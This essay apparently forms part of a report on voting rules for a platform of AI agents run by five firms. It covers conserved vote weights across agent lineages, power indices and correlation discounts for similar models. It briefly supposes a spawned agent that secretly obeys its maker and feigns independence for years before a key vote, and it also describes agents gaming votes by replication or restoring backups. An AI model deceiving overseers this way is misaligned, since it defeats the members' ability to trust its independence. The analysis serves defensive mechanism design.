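Common control of many voters, whether hidden or open, is an old problem in elections that let companies vote. On 19 June 2018 (City of Newark, 2018), the small city of Newark, Delaware, held a referendum on $28 million of capital spending. A property manager who controlled 31 LLCs, each with its own parcel of land, voted 31 times, according to *Only person with ‘heartbeat,’ not companies, should vote in Newark elections* (2019). This was legal because the city's charter gave a vote to every LLC that owned property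 there, and people could vote on behalf of an LLC as well as for themselves (Delaware Public Media, *Legislation introduced to limit LLC votes in Newark elections*).

The extra votes did not change the result, because all four questions passed by wide margins (*Newark asks state to eliminate LLC voting rights from city charter*, 2019). The council still asked the state to change the charter. The text before the Delaware General Assembly defined a natural person as a human being and gave each voter one vote, even if the voter owned several parcels or qualified as both a resident and an owner. Property owners who lived elsewhere kept their vote.

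Newark's old charter had the same defect as headcount voting, because it counted something that one person could multiply. The defect was milder in Newark because each extra company needed a piece of land in the city, whereas an extra agent needs no land. It was also easy to spot because one person cast all the votes. If 31 straw owners had voted instead, the new wording would have allowed all of their votes.

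Other towns in Delaware still let companies vote. Spotlight Delaware describes a compromise in Fenwick, where a company that owns property can cast a ballot but no person can vote more than once, whether as a company's owner or as a resident. This is close to what the five firms need. Officials would have to know who owned each company, because if the limit applied only to the person who handed in the ballot, someone with 31 companies could send 31 representatives.

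The rules are also often unclear. A lawyer reviewed every Delaware town charter for the League of Women Voters of Delaware's *LLC voting position paper 2019*, and some were so vague that the League could not tell what voting restrictions, if any, they contained.

### Delaware's rule on subsidiaries

Newark solved this by counting human beings, which suits a town better than a platform whose members are firms. Delaware's company law has a rule for firms. It bars a company from voting its own shares, whether it holds them directly or through a subsidiary, because managers could otherwise use those votes to keep themselves in office.

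Section 160(c) of the Delaware Code (2012) applies when one company holds, "directly or indirectly", a majority of the votes for a second company's directors. Any shares the second company owns in the first then cannot vote or count towards a quorum. In *Speiser v. Baker* (1987), a Delaware court considered whether companies that owned one another's shares in a circle had broken this rule. The District of Columbia has a similar ban in D.C. Code's *Voting entitlement of shares*, with an exception for special circumstances.

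Two features of the Delaware rule would be useful to the five firms. The rule removes a subsidiary's vote because of control alone, so nobody has to prove that the subsidiary would vote as its parent wished. It also covers indirect control. If the fifth firm owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of another, it has only about 26% of the economic interest in the second company, but it can choose the directors of both. On a platform with the same rule, neither company's agents would add to the fifth firm's vote.

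A majority threshold gives firms a reason to stop just short of it. With exactly 50% of another company's votes, the fifth firm would not meet Delaware's test, although it might still control the company's decisions in practice. California sets the threshold for its own ban at 25%, according to the law blog post *Why A Delaware Corporation Can Not Be A Subsidiary*. This lower threshold covers more cases, but up to three companies can each hold more than 25% of the same company, so the firms would have to decide which owner's vote that company's vote duplicates. California's definition of a subsidiary also excludes companies from other states, according to the post, so a firm could apparently escape the ban by registering elsewhere. A platform should not let its members do the same by running agents abroad.

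Delaware Code's *Corporation's powers respecting ownership, voting, etc. its own stock* also lets a company vote shares that it holds for someone else's benefit, as a trustee does, and the five firms should copy this exception. A cloud provider may hold the keys of a thousand customers' agents without deciding how any of them votes. If the platform treated the provider as the agents' controller, the customers would lose their votes because they used the same host.

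Ownership tests cannot detect control through a contract or a technical arrangement. Suppose the other four firms buy their agents from an independent supplier whose largest customer is the fifth firm. Each of the four has its own owners and a verified root, but the supplier can change the instructions of all four agents in one update. To detect this, the platform would have to ask each member who can change its agent's instructions, model or keys, and suspend the vote of any member that answers falsely.

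## Dividing one vote among an agent and its descendants

A platform that can trace agents to the firms behind them can give each firm a conserved vote, which is a fixed voting weight, without limiting how many agents the firm creates. If the fifth firm has one vote and its thirteen agents must share it, adding a fourteenth agent makes the shares smaller but leaves their sum at one. The proof that control-blind rules cannot stop replication doesn't apply to conserved votes, because the platform must know which agents belong to the same firm to make them share.

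In *Ideas wanted*, the forum discussion of human minds that run as software, one participant suggested that everybody keep their current vote and that anyone who makes a copy divide their voting power with it. If copies start with the original's opinions, making them has no political effect, and the balance shifts only when someone changes their mind. Shulman and Bostrom considered the same arrangement for humans who could duplicate themselves. Under a rival proposal, also from forum discussions of uploaded minds, the copies have one vote between them and must agree whether to let one of them cast it, divide it, or decide jointly how to cast it.

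### Four ways to share one vote

The simplest rule gives the vote to the principal, and the agents at most advise. Under a second rule, the root agent votes for its whole lineage. Under a third, each parent splits its voting weight with its children, and under a fourth, all living members of the lineage have equal fractions of the vote.

Splitting between parent and children takes a little arithmetic. The fifth firm's root starts with a weight of 1 and shares it equally with three children, so each of the four has 1/4. Each child then shares its 1/4 with three children of its own, which leaves 1/16 for the child and 1/16 for each grandchild. The lineage as a whole has

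1/4 + 3 × 1/16 + 9 × 1/16 = 1.

The weights of the original agent and its descendants sum to 1 in every generation because spawning only divides a parent's weight between the parent and its children. If a parent with weight *w* keeps *w*₀ and gives its *k* children *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, the platform accepts the division only if *w*₀ + *w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ = *w*.

| Who votes | The firm | Root | Each child | Each grandchild | Fifth firm's share of all votes |
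|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Root for its lineage | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Parents split with children | 0 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 20% |
| Equal fractions | 0 | 1/13 | 1/13 | 1/13 | 20% |

All four are replication-proof, and the other firms have no reason to join a race. (A firm with several roots would have to divide its one vote among them first, or it could gain votes by launching more roots.)

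The versions differ in who has influence inside the firm. Under equal fractions, a branch's influence within the lineage still depends on its headcount. If one of the three children starts ten more agents, its branch has 14 of the lineage's 23 members and 61% of the firm's vote. If parents instead split their votes equally with their children, the branch keeps the 1/4 it started with, however much it grows. A firm that gives all its agents the same instructions won't care about this, but agents with different goals might.

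However, if a parent splits its vote with its children, each share can depend on when the children start. If the root starts its three children one after another and halves its weight each time, the children get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and the root is left with 1/8. The other firms lose nothing, but the first child has four times the weight of the last for no good reason. The platform could avoid this by dividing the weights only when a ballot opens.

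It also matters whether a lineage casts its vote whole or in fractions. Suppose each of the five firms has thirteen agents. In three firms the agents favour a proposal by seven to six, and in the other two they all oppose it. If each lineage casts a whole vote for its majority's view, the proposal passes by three to two. If each lineage divides its vote in proportion to its agents' views, the proposal gets 3 × 7/13, or about 1.6 votes, and fails with about 3.4 against. Whole votes are simpler, but they hide minorities within a lineage.

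Conserved weights also work when a group needs a number instead of a decision, such as the chance that a software update will fail. In logarithmic pooling, the group raises each member's odds to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) includes a lemma that replacing one agent with several subagents leaves the group's forecast unchanged if the subagents' weights add up to the original agent's weight and their pooled forecast matches the original agent's forecast.

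Suppose four firms think the update is equally likely to fail or succeed, and the fifth gives odds of 4 to 1 that it will fail. With a weight of 1/5 for each firm, the pooled chance of failure is 57%. If the fifth firm's thirteen agents repeat its forecast and all seventeen agents have equal weights, the pooled chance rises to 74%. If the thirteen share the firm's weight of 1/5, it stays at 57%.

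### Spawning and deletion during a ballot

An agent might vote before it creates other agents. Suppose the root votes yes with its full weight, then creates three children and assigns each of them 1/4. If the platform accepts their ballots, the lineage has cast 1¾ votes. To prevent this, the platform can fix all weights when the ballot opens and give agents created later no weight until the next ballot. Under headcount voting, whoever chose the cut-off date might decide the result, but under this rule the fifth firm has one vote on any date.

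Someone could also restore the root from a backup made before it voted and have it vote again. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem for permissions in general. If an agent may spend 100 units and each of its two successors inherits the full limit, together they can spend 200. Zhu and Wang include "approval weight" among the things such copying multiplies. In their protocol, a fork divides the parent's authority between the successors, and restoring an old version does not restore authority it has already used. A voting platform could treat ballots the same way, provided it records used votes somewhere the agents cannot edit.

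The platform also has to decide what happens to an agent's weight when the agent stops. Suppose the nine grandchildren finish their work and the platform cancels their weights. The lineage is left with 7/16 of a vote, and the fifth firm's share of the total falls from 20% to just under 10%. Firms would then keep idle agents running to protect their votes. It is better to return the weight to the parent, or to the nearest surviving ancestor if the parent has also stopped. If no ancestor survives, the weight can go to the firm.

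Returning a deleted agent's voting weight to its parent gives the parent a reason to delete a child that disagrees with it. The platform can reduce this incentive by still counting any ballot the child cast before it was deleted and, if the child had not voted, by leaving its weight unused until the next election. But the firm can still delete a dissenting agent the day before voting opens. That is the firm's decision if the agent is only a tool, though it is much worse if agents are members in their own right, and the platform would then need to protect them from deletion as well as count their votes.

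### Merged agents, joint parents and sales

Merging agents from the same lineage is simple because their weights add up. If two of the fifth firm's grandchild agents hold 1/8 between them and merge into one program, that program holds 1/8. If the first and second firms merge their root agents, the merged agent should carry both firms' votes, but the platform should record the two weights separately so that either firm can withdraw its own. Zhu and Wang's stricter protocol gives every agent a single parent and does not let agents combine their authority by merging, though they can still cooperate.

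Two firms may also create an agent together. Each parent should then give the child part of its own vote, because if the platform treated the joint agent as a new root with its own vote, any two firms could create as many votes as they wanted. If each parent gives a tenth of its vote, the child has 1/5 of a vote, the parents keep 9/10 each, and the platform still has five votes in all.

Something similar happens in liquid democracy, where voters can pass their votes to others, who can pass them on again. *Generalizing Liquid Democracy to multi-agent delegation* (2022) finds that the total weight stays constant even if people divide their votes among several delegates, as long as the total includes votes lost in cycles. A cycle occurs if, for example, a parent passes its whole weight to its child and the child passes it back, so that neither casts it. A platform that lets agents transfer weight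 freely should therefore check for cycles, and could return any weight lost in them to the firm.

When a firm sells an agent, the agent's voting weight should stay with the firm. Otherwise firms could buy votes. If two rivals sold the fifth firm their root agents with undivided votes, it would have three of the five votes. If the fifth firm sells a grandchild to the first firm, the grandchild's 1/16 of a vote should return to its parent, and the first firm can give the agent a fraction of its own vote. If the sale takes place during a ballot, the change can wait until the ballot closes.

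### When a descendant disagrees

If only the root votes, a descendant that disagrees with it has no effect on the result unless the root can divide its ballot. Cosmos' *ADR 037* (2020) introduced divided ballots for a blockchain network whose members vote with the tokens they have committed to it. A member can put 70% of its voting power behind yes and 30% behind no, for example. The designers were thinking of companies whose stakeholders disagree and exchanges that hold tokens for many customers. The fifth firm could use the same method if one of its child agents and that child's three offspring opposed a proposal. If parents split their votes with their children, that branch has 1/4 of the vote, so the root could cast 3/4 for and 1/4 against.

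Dividing a firm's vote can change the outcome. Suppose five firms have one vote each and a proposal needs two thirds of the votes to pass. Three firms support it and a fourth opposes it. If the fifth firm casts its whole vote against it, the proposal fails with 60% support. If the fifth firm divides its vote, agents holding at least a third of that vote can pass the proposal even if everyone else in the firm opposes it.

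The firm may not want its agents to have the power to give voting weight to their children, so it matters whether a parent can take that weight back. If it can, this is a form of delegation, because the child votes only for as long as the parent approves. Otherwise, the child has a small vote of its own. A firm that uses agents as tools should prefer weight it can take back, and might as well cast the vote itself. If agents have a claim to representation, weight they can lose for disagreeing is of little use to them. The platform would then also have to set a minimum share for children, since parents might otherwise keep everything.

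### Rules that still count agents

Conserving votes achieves little if other rules still count agents. Suppose the platform's quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid decision, is more than half of the registered agents. The fifth firm's thirteen agents meet that requirement by themselves, so if the firm calls a meeting that nobody else attends, it can pass anything by one vote to none. The other firms have only four agents in total, so they cannot decide anything without the fifth firm. To avoid this, the quorum should be more than half of the voting weight.

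Speaking time has the same weakness. If each agent gets five minutes, the fifth firm has 65 of the 85 minutes. If each agent may make one proposal, the firm has thirteen of the seventeen places on the agenda, and its rivals have to spend time and money examining its proposals. If a proposal needs three sponsors, the fifth firm can supply all three itself, whereas each rival has to persuade two others. All of these allowances should go to the lineage, which can divide them among its members as it likes.

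Running an agent faster can have the same effect as running more agents. In *Ideas wanted*, someone asked whether a mind running at ten times normal speed should have ten times the voting power, because a four-year term would feel like forty years to it. Another participant replied that if money buys speed, the extra votes would give more power to the rich. Limits on speaking should apply to the length of what agents submit, because a fast agent can say far more in five minutes than a slow one.

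A minimum vote for each agent, even if meant to help agents deep in a lineage, brings back headcount voting. Suppose no agent can have less than 1/10 of a vote. The fifth firm's thirteen agents then have 1.3 votes, or 25% of the total, and 41 agents would give it a majority. If the minimum is 1/100, the firm needs 401. The platform should store exact fractions, because rounding can create such a minimum by accident. If the software rounds weights to the nearest hundredth, 200 agents with 0.005 votes each count for 0.01 each, and the lineage has two votes instead of one.

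Splitting can also increase voting power, though less obviously, when a jury is drawn by lot. *On asymptotic fairness in voting with greedy sampling* (2021) studies networks that draw participants with chances proportional to their weight until they have a set number of different participants. With a sample of two, a participant always gains voting power by splitting. The effect is stronger on a jury of five. If five firms have one agent each, each firm gets one seat. If the fifth firm then divides its weight equally among thirteen agents, it can expect about 1.6 seats and has roughly a one-in-ten chance of a majority. Its total weight is unchanged, but it can now fill several seats instead of one.

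*On Fairness in Voting Consensus Protocols* (2020) calls a scheme fair if a participant's voting power stays the same whether it splits or merges. A scheme that draws participants according to weight and counts their opinions equally is fair only if the chance of being drawn is proportional to weight. If the chance grew with the square root of weight, an agent could double its influence by splitting into four equal parts, because each part would have half the original's chance. If it grew with the square of weight, agents could gain influence by merging.

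The paper also shows that drawing agents with equal chances and adjusting for weight afterwards cannot be fair for every sample size. In a sample of one, the chosen agent decides alone, however small its weight, and the fifth firm has a 13 in 17 chance of supplying it. The five firms could instead draw by weight and put each agent back after drawing it, so one agent can fill several seats. The fifth firm can then expect one seat in five with any number of agents.

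### Weight and power

Even if every procedure is based on voting weight, splitting a vote can increase a member's measured power. If one shareholder has 51 votes, another has 49 and a simple majority decides, the second shareholder has almost half the weight but no power. Political scientists and economists measure power by how often a voter is decisive. The Shapley–Shubik index is based on voters joining the yes side one at a time. The voter whose weight brings the total up to the required number is pivotal, and a voter's index is the proportion of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal. The Banzhaf index is based on every possible group of supporters. Each voter's count is the number of groups in which its support is decisive, and its index is that count divided by the sum of all voters' counts.

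Suppose one firm has two votes, another has one, and a proposal needs all three. Whichever firm supports the proposal last is pivotal, so each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/2. If the first firm splits its votes between two agents, there are three voters, each equally likely to be last. The firm's two agents then have 2/3 of the power between them, although the firm still has only two votes.

In *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2011) bounded how much power a voter can gain or lose by splitting in two. If there are *n* voters before the split, the two parts' combined Shapley–Shubik index can be at most 2*n*/(*n* + 1) times the original. With two voters that is 4/3, as in a rise from 1/2 to 2/3. The combined index can also shrink by a factor of up to (*n* + 1)/2. The Banzhaf index can at most double, and the two parts always keep at least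 1/*n* of the original, though it isn't clear whether the loss can be that large.

Whether splitting benefits a voter depends on the number of votes required, as three examples show. In these examples, three voters have two votes each, and one splits into two voters with one vote each.

| Votes needed, out of 6 | Power before splitting | Shapley–Shubik power after | Banzhaf power after |
|---|---|---|---|
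| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Suppose a decision needs five votes and two of the three voters have four between them. They need the third voter to reach five. If the third voter splits into two parts, the other two need only one of those parts, so each part matters less.

Dividing a vote into more parts can produce larger gains. Aziz and Paterson (2009) consider a vote that must be unanimous in *False name manipulations in weighted voting games*. If one of *n* voters splits into *m* + 1 parts, those parts together have (*m* + 1)/(*n* + *m*) of the power. With five firms and twelve spawned agents, this is 13/17, or 76%, the same share as under headcount voting. Under a simple majority the rise is smaller, from 20% to 33% on the Shapley–Shubik index if the thirteen agents have equal fractions of the vote. One of them is pivotal when exactly two rivals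 and six of its relatives have joined the coalition before it.

These gains do not change any decision if the thirteen agents vote together. When unanimity is required, the fifth firm has the same veto before and after it splits. The index rises because it treats the agents as separate voters who could join a coalition at different times, but agents following one instruction all join at once.

Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021) note in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* that splitting may still matter when power earns money. A party whose vote is decisive can ask for something in return, such as funding for its own causes. Suppose the five firms require unanimity and divide $1 million of joint income according to the Shapley–Shubik index. If the fifth firm splits its vote thirteen ways, its payment rises from $200,000 to about $765,000. The other firms have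 the same reason to split, and as Aziz and Paterson point out, if they all do, each ends up with its original share.

Gafni and colleagues also found that, on the Shapley–Shubik index, the combined power of members with more than one vote is never more than twice their combined share of the votes. The Banzhaf index has no such limit. Shapley–Shubik is therefore the better choice if the firms insist on dividing the money by power, but they would do better to divide it by weight, which splitting doesn't change.

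Splitting also matters if the parts decide separately. Suppose decisions must be unanimous, and each of the fifth firm's thirteen agents would object to one proposal in twenty, independently of the others. If one agent votes for the firm, the firm blocks 5% of proposals. If all thirteen vote, it blocks 49%, because a single objection is enough. A platform that requires unanimity should therefore require the consent of every lineage, and let each lineage decide by majority whether to consent. Independent judgement might also justify giving the lineage more weight, but that would require a measure of how alike its agents are.

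### Inheriting less than a full vote

If agents have moral status, conserving votes seems unjust to members of a large lineage. A grandchild agent at the fifth firm has 1/16 of a vote while a rival firm's root agent has a full vote, though the two may run the same model and have equally strong interests. After five generations of threefold spawning, the youngest agents have 1/1,024 of a vote each. They have less only because of their ancestry, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that beings alike in function and experience have the same moral status however they came into existence.

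The same rule would be unfair if it applied to human families. Suppose each parent's vote passed in equal shares to their children when the parent died. An only child of two only children would eventually hold four votes, one from each grandparent. In a family where every couple had four children, each grandchild would hold a quarter of a vote. No democracy would accept this, even though large families often share political opinions.

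One reply is that headcount voting also makes an agent's influence depend on other agents' ancestry. When the fifth firm's root spawns twelve descendants, each rival agent's share falls from 20% to 6%, though the rivals had no part in the decision. Under conserved votes, the loss falls on the lineage that chose to grow. This reply is strongest for exact copies, because a complete copy remembers deciding to copy itself and knew then that it would have to share its vote. It is weaker for an agent of a different design, which took no part in the decision and inherits a small vote because of what its parent did.

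Another reply relies on Bostrom and Shulman's distinction between moral status and treatment. If doctors can save only one of two patients with the same status, they may have reason to choose the younger, who will benefit more. Similarly, a copy might have a smaller vote without having a lower status. But Bostrom and Shulman also say that the most important purpose of their non-discrimination principles is to prevent digital minds from becoming an abused subordinate caste. A permanent, inherited fraction of a vote could help create such a caste, particularly if the members with full votes also decided how everyone else was treated.

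A participant in *Ideas wanted* worried that someone with a hundred clones might have to split their property and guaranteed minimum income a hundred ways, as well as their vote, leaving each clone too little to live on. But an agent and its copies can share one vote without dividing every other right. Every agent can have full protection from cruelty, because protecting one takes little away from the others. It is harder to give every copy a full guaranteed income, because each new copy draws on the same budget.

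The human comparison also suggests when a descendant should have a full vote. Children get one because nobody can produce them quickly, cheaply and with predictable opinions. One proposal from the forum discussions of uploaded minds is that no method of creating a new voter should be significantly faster, cheaper or more predictable than raising a human child to eighteen. Today's spawned agents fail on all three counts, but a digital mind that met this standard could vote in its own right without giving anyone an easy way to manufacture a majority.

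Agents that might one day pass need a way out of the lineage. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, a descendant can continue independently only with a new grant of authority from a source outside its old lineage. If voting followed the same rule, the fifth firm could not sponsor its own agent for membership. The other firms, or an outside body, would have to be satisfied that the fifth firm could no longer change the agent's instructions, model or keys. The agent's old fraction of a vote would return to its lineage so that the agent didn't vote twice.

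If the members admit one descendant that still secretly follows the fifth firm, the firm controls two votes of six, or 33%. After four such mistakes, it controls five of nine and regains its majority. The members could admit one descendant at a time and see how it votes before admitting another, but a descendant that secretly obeys its maker could vote against it on small matters for years, then side with it on an important decision.

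## Discounting the votes of similar agents

Under a conserved vote, the fifth firm gets one vote whether its thirteen agents are exact copies or have spent a year learning different things. If they have learned different things, the other firms may lose useful information by treating their views as a single vote. A compromise is to let a group's voting weight grow with its size, but more slowly the more alike its members think.

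### Evidence and interests

Whether similar agents' votes should count for less depends on what the vote is for. Suppose the firms vote on which of two software fixes will work. One answer is right, and each vote is evidence about which one. If an agent is a copy of another and has read the same logs, it will usually reach the same conclusion, so its vote adds almost no evidence.

A vote on how to divide the electricity bill is different, because members use it to show the others what they stand to lose. If two firms would each lose $10,000 under a plan, the total loss is $20,000 however alike the firms are, and counting them as 1.1 firms would leave out nearly half of it. The same would be true of agents with interests of their own, but agents without such interests have no loss to report, so they need no extra weight.

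A participant in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, a forum thread about a proposal by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, asked whether a system uses voters "as pain sensors or as decision makers". A million people who say that something should be done about climate change show how many care, but they give no more guidance on what to do than one person who says it.

### The effective number of votes

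When votes pool judgements, statisticians can calculate how many independent votes a group of similar voters is worth. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) takes the formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling.

Suppose *n* agents estimate the same quantity. Each agent's error has variance *s*², and the errors of any two agents have an average correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0, one agent's error is no guide to another's, and if *r* is 1, they make identical errors. The variance of the group's average is

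[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.

The average of *m* independent estimates would have variance *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r* but never reaches it, except when *r* is 1, in which case *m* is always 1. The table shows what the fifth firm's agents would count as, with the square root of their number for comparison.

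| Agents | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.25 | *r* = 0.2 | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.08 | 1.60 | 2.29 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 13 | 1.10 | 1.86 | 3.25 | 3.82 | 3.61 |
| 17 | 1.10 | 1.89 | 3.40 | 4.05 | 4.12 |
| 40 | 1.11 | 1.95 | 3.72 | 4.55 | 6.32 |
| 121 | 1.11 | 1.98 | 3.90 | 4.84 | 11.00 |
| No limit | 1.11 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | No limit |

If the other four firms have one full vote each, the fifth firm can never outvote them as long as *r* is at least 0.25. If *r* is 0.2, it ties with them when it runs sixteen agents and wins with seventeen. The rule is not strictly replication-proof even when *r* is high. At 0.9, running thirteen agents instead of one raises the firm's share of the vote from 20% to 21.6%, but few firms would bother to run twelve extra agents for that. At 0.2, running thirteen agents raises its share to 49%.

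This result is consistent with the proof that control-blind rules cannot stop replication, because that proof covers rules that use only the number of votes, and this rule also uses data on how alike the voters are. Its protection therefore depends on those data.

The formula describes averages, and a majority vote can do worse or better than it suggests. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a majority vote among very many voters still errs whenever a shared cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If a gap in training has that effect on one question in ten, no number of copies will get the error rate below 10%. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) points out that voting can do better than the formula suggests on open-ended questions, where wrong answers tend to differ. Five agents with the right answer will outvote eight that each give a different wrong one.

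### Square-root weighting

A simpler rule gives a group of *n* agents √*n* votes, so nobody has to measure how alike they are. Thirteen agents count as 3.6, sixteen tie with the other four firms, and seventeen win. A firm also needs seventeen agents to win at *r* = 0.2, but the square-root rule sets no upper limit on a group's votes. Against a hundred rivals with one vote each, a firm would need 10,001 agents, compared with 101 if every agent had a full vote. Casting those votes would cost about $100 at the earlier assumption of one cent per agent.

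The square root also makes it more important to know which agents belong together. If the fifth firm passes off its thirteen agents as unrelated groups of five, four and four, they count as 2.24 + 2 + 2 = 6.24. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes the same weakness in blockchain votes that take the square root of each wallet's tokens, where an owner can split tokens among any number of wallets.

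Even voters with one wallet each can gain by cooperating. Suppose two people have 100 tokens each, and each cares about a different project. Acting alone, each gives their project √100 = 10 votes. If both put 50 tokens on each project, each project gets 2 × √50, or about 14 votes, which is √2 times as many.

### How often language models err together

The correlation formula needs a value for *r*, and since 2025 several groups have measured how often language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set of 12,032 questions and 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models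 from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

These percentages leave out questions that only one of the two models got wrong, so they are not values of *r*. Kohli measured *r* for nine models from seven developers by asking them how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

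More capable models may be more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, even though the models came from three different companies. A panel of five small open models, each with two prompts, was much less accurate, but its errors correlated at only 0.21. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

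Copies of one model are the most relevant case for the five firms. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from fifteen open models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. The errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. Thirty copies therefore counted as 1.10 independent ones, and averaging their answers cut the typical error by only 1.7%. Averaging removes the random variation between answers, but not the model's usual error on a question, which all its copies share.

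*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge data for online shops, and likewise found a higher correlation between judges from the same model family (0.53) than between judges from different families (0.34). The 21 judges were equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge.

| Voters | *r* | What thirteen would count as |
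|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.906 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as forecasters (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.27 |
| Different small models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.591 | 1.61 |
| Three leading models of 2026 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.68 |
| Nine models from seven developers (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.28 |
| Five small models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.74 |

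All but the last of these are above 0.25, so most such groups could never outvote four independent members. The figure for copies comes from models much smaller than the leading ones and from one kind of question, so it is a rough guide to what the fifth firm's agents would do.

The fifth firm could also use different models instead of copies. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the average correlation fell to 0.19. At that level, fourteen agents would outvote the other four firms. A correlation discount gives the fifth firm a reason to buy a varied collection of models. This is harmless if the models vote according to their own judgment, but less so if the firm tells them how to vote.

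### Voting among copies

Experiments on voting mostly agree with the formula. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) had growing numbers of identical agents vote on seven sets of problems, using three small models. Accuracy rose with the first few agents and then levelled off. Two agents with different configurations could match or exceed the accuracy of sixteen identical ones. Varying only the agents' personas also helped a little. On school mathematics problems, sixteen agents voting with different personas got 92.1% right, compared with 89.7% for sixteen with the same persona.

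Fortuna and Bertalanič were less successful with varied prompts, as the improvement was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the number of prompts they tried. A persona changes how an agent approaches a problem but doesn't give it new facts, so a firm probably can't make thirteen copies into independent advisers by giving them different job titles. There is a better case for giving extra weight to agents that have read different documents or run different tests.

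Letting copies discuss a question before they vote seems to add little accuracy. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), three copies of one model that deliberated to a consensus were no more accurate than the average of that model's separate answers, whereas groups of different models did better. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that three rounds of debate among teams of copies reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but hardly changed the shared error. Unanimity within a lineage after a debate is therefore weak evidence that its answer is right.

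Mixing models does not guarantee a good majority either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of its questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the others tended to make the same mistake and outvoted it. If the five firms only want the right answer and know which agent is most accurate, they may do better to ask that agent than to vote.

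### Correlation discounts in voting and funding

Most of the practical work on discounting similar voters comes from quadratic voting and quadratic funding. In quadratic voting, each voter has a budget of credits, and spending *v* credits on a question buys √*v* votes. In quadratic funding, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, and a sponsor pays the difference between that amount and the donations. One person who gives $100 raises $100 for a project, while a hundred people who give $1 each raise 100² = $10,000.

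Someone who splits $100 among a hundred false accounts also raises $10,000. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), which introduced the method, calls collusion and this kind of fraud the method's central vulnerabilities.

Buterin's proposal starts by rewriting the sponsor's payment as a sum over pairs of donors. A pair who give *a* and *b* to the same project generate a subsidy of 2√(*ab*). He multiplies this by

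*k* = *M* / (*M* + *T*),

where *T* measures how much the two have given to the same projects and *M* is a constant that the organisers choose. If *M* is $10, a pair with a *T* of $90 gets only a tenth of the usual subsidy. Another participant in the thread suggested using the idea for votes, so that two people whose votes had matched in past polls would have less influence in the next one.

The discount limits how much each pair of accounts can gain, but not the number of pairs. Two colluding accounts can extract at most 2*M*, or $20 in this example, however much they donate. Thirteen accounts form 78 pairs and can extract up to $1,560, so colluders can still gain by creating more accounts. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen found in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (2023) that pairwise discounting did not meet their definition of collusion resistance.

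A later version discounts groups. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) describes its use at Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software. For each pair of donor groups, the algorithm adds a subsidy only if a project has support from members of each group who don't belong to the other. Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* describes one case the algorithm was meant to catch, in which 207 wallets created around the same time had donated similar amounts to one project and to nothing else.

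Organisers used the new algorithm, alone or blended with the old one, in 32 of 38 funding rounds, which paid out about $4 million. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight round managers, all of whom thought the new algorithm distributed money better. This is decent evidence that organisers like it, though one of the researchers had worked part-time for Gitcoin. It doesn't show that the discounts matched how independent the donors were.

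Miller and colleagues extend the method to voting by taking the square root of the funding that a proposal would have received. Suppose each agent in the five-firm case spends one credit and each firm is a group. The fifth firm's thirteen credits come from one group, so they earn no subsidy and count as √13 ≈ 3.6 votes. The other firms' four credits come from four groups and count as four votes. The fifth firm would win if it had seventeen agents, since √17 ≈ 4.1, so the method here amounts to square-root weighting. Using it also requires knowing which agents belong to the fifth firm, and a platform with that information could use a conserved vote instead.

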